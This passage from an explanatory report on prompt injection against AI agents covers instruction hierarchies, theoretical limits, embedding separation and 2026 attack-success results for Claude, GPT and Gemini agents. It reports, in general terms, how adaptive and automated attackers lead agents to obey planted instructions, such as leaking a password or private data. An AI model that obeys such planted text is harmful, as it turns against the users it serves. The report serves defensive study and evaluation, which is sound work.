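Resistance would be much simpler if an agent could ignore every instruction outside its user's own messages. Wallace and colleagues took this approach for web pages and tool results in 2024, though they acknowledged that never following lower-ranked text would badly damage a model's usefulness. A coding agent could hardly work that way, because it relies on a project's files to learn how to run the tests and which conventions to follow, and a user may ask it to carry out the steps in a setup guide. In the login example, if the stranger's bug report also lists steps for reproducing the fault, the agent should follow those steps while ignoring the instruction to send out the password.

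A ranking of sources doesn't settle which is which. Guo and colleagues state their rule precisely:

1. Start with every possible response.
2. Take the sources in order of rank, and for each one keep only the responses that its instructions allow.
3. If a source's instructions would leave no responses at all, ignore those instructions and move on.

Suppose the only higher-ranked instruction is the user's request to fix the login bug. The agent could fix the bug and also send the password to the stranger, so the stranger's instruction is compatible with the request, and the rule taken literally would have the agent follow it. The agent should refuse because strangers must not get the password, even though the user never said so. A developer can write some of these limits into the system message, but nobody can list them all, so the model has to judge what its user would have authorised.

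Wallace and colleagues partly addressed this problem by telling the model to ignore unrelated instructions as well as conflicting ones. But deciding which instructions are unrelated also takes judgment. If the model is fixing a login bug, an instruction to install a new software package might be irrelevant, or installing it might be the only way to fix the bug.

Attackers take advantage of this uncertainty. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a person into helping. One 2025 email that looked like ordinary office business worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests. OpenAI compares spotting such an email to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. If a message falsely states that the user has approved something, the model can't detect the falsehood from the message's rank alone.

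### What cured SQL injection

Databases provide an example of a real guarantee. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into an ordinary form, such as a search box, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command and the data apart. David C notes that these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults.

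Wallace and colleagues used the same comparison to support their ranking. They argued that databases became safe when they stopped treating users' input as privileged commands, and that a ranking would give language models a similar notion of privilege. But a database engine enforces the separation between commands and data on every query, whereas a model only learns the ranking and still receives both through one channel.

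David C therefore describes training as an attempt to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its special access by someone who lacks that access. Engineers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary programs, but he thinks they cannot fully fix it in a language model and can only make attacks less likely and less damaging.

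Developers cannot offer a guarantee today because of the shared channel. That doesn't establish how often a well-trained model will fail, and a learned distinction could in principle become extremely reliable. Some researchers have tried to prove that the distinction can never be perfect.

### What the proofs establish

The best-known result concerns harmful behaviour in general, not just injections. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. Before any prompt, the bad component has a weight α, which training can make tiny. But each sentence in a prompt that the bad component would be much more likely to produce than the good one shifts the balance towards the bad component, and these shifts multiply.

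Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad component. The number of sentences this takes is at most

(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

Here β measures how different the two components are, and ε is how close the model's behaviour score must come to the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to +1. If β is 5, ε is 0.1 and α is one in a hundred million, the formula gives a prompt length of about 4.4 sentences. If training makes the behaviour ten thousand times rarer, the length rises to about 6.3 sentences. These values of α and β lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. Training can therefore make a behaviour extremely rare while adding only about two sentences to the prompt that brings it out.

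The theorem says that a long enough prompt can draw out any behaviour that keeps a non-zero probability, but only under several assumptions that summaries often omit. The bad component has to stay distinguishable from the good one however long the prompt becomes, and it has to behave badly whatever the prompt contains. The model's weights must stay fixed, and nothing else can correct the model as it answers. The theorem also covers only the next sentence the model produces, while an attack on an agent may need a long series of actions.

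The theorem shows that a suitable prompt exists, but an attacker still has to find it. The proof builds the prompt out of text from the bad component, and nobody can extract that component from an actual model. Wolf and colleagues used a substitute, a copy of Llama 2 they had trained to behave badly. A few sentences of its text were enough to make the safety-trained version behave badly too. An attacker without such a copy might have to search by trial and error, and the theorem doesn't establish how long that would take. Someone who plants text on a web page also controls only part of what the agent reads. Wolf and colleagues show that the prompt length at which the theorem guarantees success grows when a developer adds protective instructions, and also when the conversation includes the model's own well-behaved replies.

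The formula gives only an upper limit, so an attacker may succeed with a shorter prompt. For the two behaviours that Wolf and colleagues tested, β was about five times as high after safety training as before it. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to trigger.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, address prompt injection directly. They consider how well anyone could tell trusted text from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal representations. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

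½ × (1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text look identical inside the model and 1 when they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, the error rate would still be 1%, and it would reach zero only at a distance of 1. Pant and colleagues add that finite training cannot cover the endless ways of encoding the same content. They conclude that if a model processes all its text together, there is no guarantee that changing only the encoding will never affect its decisions.

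This result is narrower than it may sound. Pant and colleagues assume without proof that trusted and untrusted text overlap in the model's deeper layers. Their standard is so strict that one harmless change of decision would violate it. The proof sets no minimum on how often attacks succeed, and they say that some defences work better than others. The proof also doesn't cover models whose design blocks untrusted text from influencing the parts that choose actions, or systems where outside software makes those choices.

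### Separating instructions from data inside the model

Some researchers are trying to build the missing distinction between instructions and data into the model. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Normally the word "send" gets the same embedding whether the user typed it or a stranger planted it in a file. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of all data by 90 degrees, so the model receives different numbers for the same word depending on where it came from. The surrounding software decides which text to rotate, so an attacker cannot undo the rotation with clever wording.

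Zverev and colleagues trained six open models on ordinary instructions, without training them to resist attacks. On one set of injections hidden in text, the rotation cut the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another set, the rate fell only from 45% to 36%. To check that the rotation was responsible, they removed it from the planted text alone, and the model followed the injected instructions almost twice as often.

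Information about where text came from doesn't seem to be enough to prevent attacks, however. In the version of Llama 3.1 with rotated data, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish instructions from data at the first layer. Attacks on that model still succeeded 41.3% of the time on one benchmark, barely less than the 43.3% without the rotation. This complicates the view of Ye and colleagues that confusion about roles is the root of the problem, because the model had the information but didn't always use it. Training against injections might teach it to do so more reliably, and Zverev and colleagues suggest combining their method with other defences.

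The method is still far from protecting agents like Claude Code. Zverev and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges, with models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the software has to separate data from instructions in advance. A setup guide that the user wants followed doesn't fit neatly into either category.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data among the field's open problems and says it still needs a precise definition. It also points out that separation would not stop some attacks, because false data can mislead an agent that follows only its user's instructions. If the stranger's bug report lists the wrong file as the cause, the agent may damage working code while doing what the user asked.

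### Does the failure rate have to be zero?

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. It argued that better training and other safeguards can still keep reducing the risk to browser agents and make attacks harder to carry out. It wants people to trust an agent as they would a capable colleague who knows about security.

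This is a reasonable reply to anyone who demands perfection, since people rely on plenty of security measures that sometimes fail. But the acceptable failure rate depends on how much damage the agent could do, so a rate that is fine for one agent might be far too high for another. Anthropic wrote of its own browser agent that even a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk". David C concludes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites whenever the task doesn't require an account.

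## How often do well-trained agents still obey a planted instruction?

In tests from 2026, the share of attacks that worked on leading agents ranged from zero to almost a third, sometimes for the same model. The share depends on who is attacking, what the agent is doing at the time, and which safeguards are running.

### Why fixed attack sets mislead

The easiest way to test an agent is to rerun attacks that worked on earlier models. Anyone can repeat such a test and compare scores. But because the attacks never change, a developer can train a model to recognise them without making it much harder to fool with other attacks. A real attacker who fails will also try something else. The model from OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* experiment, for example, scored perfectly against fixed attacks, but people who revised their attempts could still manipulate it.

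A defence can perform far worse against attackers who adapt to it than on a fixed test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the team chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it. Their automated attackers repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the target's response and used the score to improve the next proposal. More than 500 people also looked for attacks in an online competition the team held. The attack success rate rose above 90% against most of the defences.

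Some of the 12 were forms of trained resistance, including MetaSecAlign, a language model trained to ignore planted instructions. It obeyed only 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks, but an automated search for better attacks raised the rate to 96%. Adaptive attacks also beat the four detectors that scan text for injections, three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Human attackers were more successful than the automated search. On a selected group of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every case.

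These rates are not estimates for Claude or GPT-6. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how many resources that would take. They also did not test the full training that a large developer gives its own agents. In image recognition, they note, training has given real protection only when researchers generated new attacks during training. OpenAI has since trained its models in roughly that way, in *IH-Challenge* and for the Atlas browser.

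One rule for reading test results does carry over. Although testers can prove that a defence fails by breaking it, an unsuccessful attempt shows only that their own attacks, with the effort they spent, were not enough.

Developers have changed their tests accordingly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the test report released with the model in July, cites the paper and warns that fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security". Claude models had also reached near-perfect scores on most public injection benchmarks, so those benchmarks could no longer distinguish one model from the next. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had likewise saturated the usual robustness tests, and describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained to find new weaknesses.

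### Four tests of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reports four injection tests. One is a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. Gray Swan built it with the British and American government AI testing institutes and several developers. Its 28 scenarios involve irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. The attacks are 1,130 competition entries that had worked well across several models.

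Single attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol they were 3.1% and 20.0%, so one attempt on Sol was more likely to work than 15 on Opus 5. Muse Spark, the most resistant model from a developer other than Anthropic, had a 15-attempt rate of 16.5%. The comparison may understate Claude's lead because, as Anthropic notes, the Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the testers reached the others through public services that might have had some.

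The other three tests cover different surfaces, meaning the kinds of environment in which an agent works:

- In the coding test, an automated attacker from Gray Swan called Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios.
- The computer-use test also used Shade, with 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Here the agent operates a graphical interface directly, as a person would.
- In the browser test, the attacks came from professional red-teamers, people whose job is to attack a system to find its weaknesses. They had 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios.

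The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models could reason before acting. Sonnet 5 is smaller than Opus 5, and Mythos 5 belongs to Anthropic's most powerful line.

| Model | Coding, no safeguards | Computer use, no safeguards | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 0.08%, 1 of 129 |
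| Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

Opus 5's failure rate was eight to thirteen times lower than Opus 4.8's on every surface. The models came out two months apart, so training can reduce the failure rate quickly.

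The failures were concentrated in a few scenarios. In the computer-use test, Opus 5 gave way about 15 times in 2,800 attempts, always in the same scenario. In the browser test, it gave way about 48 times, all in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Attacks in those 11 scenarios succeeded in over 40% of 110 attempts, so an attacker who happens on one of them has a much better chance than the 3.70% average suggests.

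Anthropic says its tests deliberately favour the attacker. The attacker practises on the exact scenarios in the test and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and each failed attempt makes detection more likely.

The tests are also easier than they look, because the attackers had adapted to the scenarios but not to the newest model. Gray Swan developed its coding attacker against earlier models and then used it on Opus 5. Anthropic's browser attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7, according to a card that Anthropic published in September. Outside the tests, anyone can buy access to Opus 5 and practise on it. Anthropic's earlier cards included results from a bug bounty in which outsiders attacked its latest model directly, but Anthropic was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published the July card. The results therefore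 don't cover the kind of attacker that did best in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

### What changed in September

Anthropic published its next set of results on 1 September, with Claude Fable 5.1. Fable models are the generally available versions of the Mythos models, with stronger safeguards against misuse. By then Gray Swan had enlarged its benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

On the new version, 0.4% of single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, as did 4.8% of attackers given 15 attempts. Both rates were about twice the model's July rates. Fable 5.1 did better, at 0.1% and 1.0%. The best model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% with 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

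The rise for Opus 5 illustrates a problem with testing against a fixed set of attacks. The model did not change between July and September, but people found new attacks. A published rate measures how well a model resists the attacks known on the day of the test, so it can go out of date even if the model stays the same.

Gray Swan's competitions provide similar evidence. Models that were targeted in the competitions tend to score worse on the benchmark, because competitors tailored their attacks to them. Anthropic therefore leaves those models out of its comparison. This is fair, but it means the remaining models are tested with attacks that people wrote to defeat other models.

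The coding results changed more. Opus 5's attack success rate rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 13 to 27 out of 40. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 scenarios. Sonnet 5's figures stayed at about 0.3% and seven scenarios.

A change in the set-up probably explains part of this. For the first time, the tests ran with the classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking and biology. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. This happened in about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs on Gray Swan's benchmark, though it didn't affect the results there. But Shade had succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of coding attempts in July, so some of the failures in the September coding test may be Opus 4.8's. Because customers' requests are also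 redirected to Opus 4.8, the new figure is a more realistic measure of the product, but it is less informative about Fable 5.1 itself.

The September card also corrects an error by Gray Swan, which had labelled some runs of the newest Claude models "without thinking" when the models had reasoned before acting. The error does not affect the table above, because all of its figures are for models with reasoning switched on.

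Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. But Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Opus 5.5 refused harmful requests from users less often than any other model in Anthropic's agent tests, so resistance to injections and willingness to refuse a user can evidently change in different directions.

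### GPT-6 and Gemini 4

OpenAI reports its results in a form that is hard to compare with Anthropic's. Its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered injections in one section on known attacks against connectors, which link the model to outside services. VentureBeat compared the two companies' cards and pointed out that OpenAI gave a robustness score, where higher is better.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct injections and 97.13% robust against indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The model therefore failed about once in 10,000 direct cases and about once in 35 indirect ones. A single score does not show the attack success rate for coding, computer use or browsing specifically. The 2.87% failure rate on indirect injections is comparable to Opus 5's 3.70% in the browser test only if the attacks were equally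 strong.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes attacks on agents during long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The company says this is the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in finding such failures. If the claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon resisted every attack in the other known benchmarks and failed only when tested on a harder one.

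The rates for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Sol describe models that their makers have since replaced. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

### Claude Code and Codex on the same attacks

One test put the public versions of Claude Code and Codex, as of 17 July 2026, through the same scenarios. Anthropic commissioned it from Trajectory Labs, an outside company, and published the results when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one 10 times, for 720 attempts per configuration. An attempt counted as successful if the agent took an action that could have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

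| Agent | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |

The average of 0.09% is about two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts across the three Claude models. Codex obeyed the planted instruction 137 times out of 720 with Full Access and 42 times with Auto-review. Claude Code with its checks off was far harder to hijack than Codex with a second agent reviewing its riskier requests, so the choice of model mattered more than the reviewer on these scenarios.

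The size of the gap warrants caution, partly because Anthropic paid for the test and decided to publish it. Trajectory Labs also developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that does not appear in the results. That choice could favour either company's models. Attacks that work on one Claude model may carry over better to its successors than to a GPT model, because models from one company share much of their training. But Anthropic may have trained the newer models to withstand the kinds of attack that had worked on Opus 4.7. The same effort spent developing attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5 would probably have produced higher rates for that model.

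The set-up also left out the safeguards in the two companies' own browser extensions, because both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built. Anthropic acknowledges that the newer version of Auto-review could change the results.

Even with these reservations, the result for Claude is good evidence of strong trained resistance. The scenarios were new to Anthropic, the attacks were new to every model in the comparison, and the three models almost never obeyed a planted instruction without help. But a low rate on one set of scenarios does not establish how the same model will do on others. Fable 5 obeyed at most twice in 720 attempts here, while Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model, obeyed about 383 times in 1,290 attempts in Anthropic's browser test. Fable's extra safeguards against misuse might account for part of the difference. Most of it must come from the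 scenarios and the attacks, even though the attacks in both tests started from Opus 4.7.

### Resistance varies with the surface

The same model can be nearly immune to planted instructions in one kind of work and easy to hijack in another. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, without any safeguards, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers who kept trying succeeded much more often.

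Anthropic's coding, computer-use and browser tests have different attackers and different numbers of attempts, so their results are not cleanly comparable. Gray Swan's benchmark allows a better comparison because its attacks all come from the same competitions. Within 15 attempts, attackers had a 4.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 in computer use, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tasks that use other tools. The Trajectory Labs test found a similar pattern for OpenAI's models, which obeyed planted instructions more often when they worked through a browser's screen than when their tools returned text.

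Part of the explanation may be how much the agent can do. A browser agent can open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and Anthropic points out that an attacker who influences the agent can exploit any of these actions. The form of the attack may matter too. In computer use, the agent often sees the planted instruction in a screenshot, among the buttons and menus it needs for its task. Developers have probably had less practice training models to tell the two apart in images than in text.

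The difference matters when an agent starts reading a new kind of content. A developer might test a coding agent on files and command output, find a very low attack success rate and then give it a browser. The earlier result would be weak evidence of how the agent handles instructions planted in web pages.

### A more capable model can be easier to hijack

Until the summer, resistance seemed likely to keep improving with each generation. VentureBeat reported in June that, in Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, attacks worked 50.7% of the time on Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% on Opus 4.8 and 5.9% on Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most restricted model.

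Mythos 5 broke the pattern in the July results, where attackers hijacked it in 29.7% of browser attempts, about five times the rate for Mythos Preview. They hijacked the smaller Sonnet 5 in only 0.93% of attempts. Yet when Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it reported that the model had achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's external injection benchmark. Someone who had seen only that result would have expected Mythos 5 to do well in a browser.

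More capable models aren't consistently easier to hijack. Of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, the most capable, Sol, was the hardest to hijack on Gray Swan's benchmark in July. With 15 attempts, 20.0% of attackers succeeded against Sol, compared with 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. A more capable model may be better at recognising deception, but it may also be better at carrying out whatever instruction it accepts. The outcome probably depends on how each version was trained, including which attack surfaces the training covered.

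How often a model obeys a planted instruction can depend on whether it reasons before acting. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 obeyed planted instructions in 31.5% of browser attempts when it reasoned and 17.8% when it didn't. In coding, reasoning instead lowered the rate from 17.44% to 7.03%.

A company cannot assume that a new model will resist planted instructions at least as well as the one it replaces. If it has relaxed a limit because of a test result, it needs to repeat the test for each new version, in the environments where the agent will work. A company that moved a browser agent from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 without retesting would have gained a more powerful agent that was five times as easy to hijack.

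### What "without safeguards" measures

For the browser test, Anthropic ran each model in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, with the injection probes and the action classifier switched off, so any resistance came from the model itself. The 29.7% for Mythos 5 does not describe the risk to a Cowork user, because every customer session has at least the probes. Anthropic published the figure to compare the model's own behaviour with its safest configuration.

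The hijacking rate without auto mode helps show whether trained resistance can replace containment, because it measures the model's resistance on its own. Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 all scored zero with auto mode on, but with it off, attackers hijacked Mythos 5 about 32 times as often as Sonnet 5. A developer who saw only the zeros might wrongly trust Mythos 5 in a product without those safeguards.

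Press coverage can blur the distinction between results for a model alone and results with auto mode. The title of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* credits the model, but the article reports that the attack success rate is zero only with auto mode and 3.7% for Opus 5 alone.

The results with auto mode are more relevant to a company that keeps auto mode and removes only the sandbox, since the probes and the classifier would still be running. But these results are evidence about the defenses in combination, so they apply only while every part stays in place.

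Testing a model without its added safeguards is also becoming harder. As its models have grown more capable, Anthropic has begun requiring outside testers to keep the blocking classifiers on. The September coding tests were therefore run with only the injection probes off, and an older model may have produced some of the answers. Gray Swan has to test other developers' models through their public services, where outsiders may not know which safeguards are running.

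## What do test results say about an agent attacked repeatedly for months?

A deployed agent may work for months, and an attacker who fails once can try again with a different email. Most published attack success rates cover a single attempt, or a test that lasts a few days at most. Calculating the risk over months from those rates requires assumptions that the test data don't fully support.

### Adding up the attempts

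Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case the attacker succeeds at least once, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Under this formula, an attacker who makes one attempt a day for 180 days, with a 0.2% chance of success each time, has a 30% chance of getting through at least once. At 1% per attempt, the chance is 84%.

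Some tests report both the rate per attempt and the result of many attempts, so readers can check the formula. Anthropic published several such pairs for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface.

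| Test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
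| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% (27 of 40 scenarios) | 33% (13 of 40) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% (9 of 14 scenarios) | 7% (1 of 14) |

The formula predicts too many successes in every row. Rounding could explain most of the gap in the first row, where a true rate of 0.15% would round to 0.2% and give 2.2% after 15 attempts, but it can't explain the gaps in the other rows.

### Weaknesses cluster

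The formula is wrong because it assumes p is the same in every scenario. If nine of ten agents never obey a planted instruction and the tenth obeys one time in ten, the average rate is 1%. If an attacker makes 100 attempts on each agent, the formula predicts that about six of the ten will obey at least once. In fact, only the tenth agent will, almost certainly.

The measured result falls further below the prediction when weaknesses are spread less evenly across scenarios. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^n flattens as p rises, so a few scenarios with a high p add less to the final count than the same total p spread evenly across all scenarios. Opus 5's computer-use result is close to the extreme case, because all its failures came from one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked.

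This means most users' agents may withstand hundreds of attempts, even though at the average rate at least one would probably succeed. But if an agent has a weak spot where each attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 98%, compared with only 24% at the published average of 0.54%. Users usually have no way of knowing which kind of agent they have.

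Clustering also doesn't change the expected number of hijacked agents when an attacker tries many agents once each. If someone sends an injection to a thousand agents and the average success rate is 0.2%, the expected number is two. Anthropic points out in its September card that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without targeting anyone in particular. The successes may still be uneven over time, because one email might fail everywhere and the next might work on every agent with a similar set-up.

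### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The most detailed public record of people attacking agents persistently comes from a three-week competition that Gray Swan held in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, competing for a prize pool of $40,000. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

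The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Participants did not run out of attacks that worked, even against the most resistant models. For some models, the number of successes jumped partway through, possibly because someone found a widely effective attack and others reused it.

The weaknesses were clustered here too. Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, an average of about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the formula predicts that participants would break about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Participants chose which scenarios to attack and may have neglected the hard ones, which could explain some of the gap.

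Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Overall, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5 and 53% on the open model Qwen3 VL. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, but none that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker therefore can't do much against the best models by practising on a cheap, weak one, but attacks that beat the best model often work on the others too.

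In an earlier and larger competition, a substantial share of attacks also carried over to other models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the month-long challenge, which collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. Over 60,000 of the attacks succeeded. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, put the share that carried over to other models at 15–50%.

Attacks that transfer between scenarios may matter even more. In the later competition, 63 nearly identical attacks worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A risk estimate that treats agents as independent would leave out the chance that one discovery exposes many of them at once.

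Dziemian and colleagues caution that their rates are an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they needed to trigger. But they had only one turn to do it, so the competition did not measure attacks that build up gradually.

### When the attacker keeps improving

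The formula also assumes that p stays the same across attempts. An attacker who learns from failures raises p, and automated attackers can keep learning for as long as someone pays for the computing.

In Anthropic's September card, Gray Swan's usual automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of coding attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios, and at least once in every scenario. Opus 4.8 again answered some of the requests, but Anthropic says that attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Sonnet 5 held up best among the models without a fallback to Opus 4.8, but attacks still succeeded in 19.47% of attempts and 36 of 40 scenarios.

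Anthropic sees this as a stress test rather than a description of real attackers, but plans to make the stronger version its main coding benchmark. The comparison shows that p in the formula depends on the attacker as well as the model, so p could be far higher by an agent's sixth month even if its model hasn't changed.

Switching on injection probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%. With repeated attempts, the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios, because at that rate it was very unlikely to fail 200 times in a row.

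Google DeepMind has measured how an attacker's success grows within a single run. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 attacking agents work in teams, share notes and see how close each attempt had come. The agents had up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and target, the attackers broke 13 scenarios within the first 150 attempts and 34 by the end. At a constant rate, they would have broken about 26. Against the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, they broke 66 scenarios within 150 attempts and 90 by the end, almost exactly as many as they would have at a constant rate.

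So the successes didn't tail off as they did for Opus 4.5, where ten times as many attempts only about doubled the share of successes. Attacks succeeded in the easiest scenarios first, but learning during the run probably made up for that. With 100 scenarios, chance could explain part of Gemini 4 Argon's excess over a constant rate, but the results show no sign of a plateau.

These results probably overstate the danger, because the planted instructions asked for harmless actions unrelated to the task, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. A model that follows such instructions might still refuse to send out a password. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions to test whether a model respects the source of an instruction, separately from whether it recognises harm. They also turned off Google's defences outside the model.

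### Live bug bounties

Bug bounties, in which a developer pays outsiders for each weakness they find in a current product, are closer to real conditions than tests that replay old attacks.

Before releasing Sonnet 5, Anthropic ran a one-week bounty with Gray Swan, covering 11 new scenarios. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. They succeeded in 0.19% of attempts against both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, 1.41% against Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% against GPT-5.5 and 6.66% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. The highest rate for any model was 14.29%. The Claude models ran without the extra protections Anthropic uses in its products, while the others ran as their developers offer them to customers.

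Opus 4.8 did surprisingly well in the bounty's coding scenarios, where people succeeded in 0.41% of attempts. Gray Swan's usual automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% in its own coding test, but that test used different scenarios, and the attacker had trained on them. A week may be too short for people to discover what an attacker can learn through extended practice.

The prize rules probably lower the bounty's rates as well. Each participant could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, so someone who had found an attack had little reason to repeat it, whereas a criminal would repeat it as often as possible. The bounty's rate is useful for estimating how hard the first success is, but much less useful for estimating how many agents an attacker could hijack afterwards.

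Gray Swan's newest bounty is longer and targets agents in the software that customers use with them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes it as a three-week public contest that Reflection is sponsoring with other labs. Gray Swan had already held its injection competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026, but it changes the scenarios and models between rounds, so these contests don't amount to a months-long attack on one agent.

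### How long jailbreaks take to find, and how long they last

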